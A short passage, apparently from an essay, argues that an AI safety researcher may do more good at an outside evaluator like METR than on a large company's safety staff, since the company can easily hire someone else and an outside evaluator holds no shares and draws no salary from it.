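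A researcher choosing between a company with hundreds of safety staff and an outside group like METR has a good reason to choose the outside group, since the company can easily hire someone else. Carlsmith's reason for joining Anthropic would apply to her if she had a rare skill that the company needed. Otherwise, she could assess the same company's models as an embedded evaluator, without owning its shares or depending on it for her salary.
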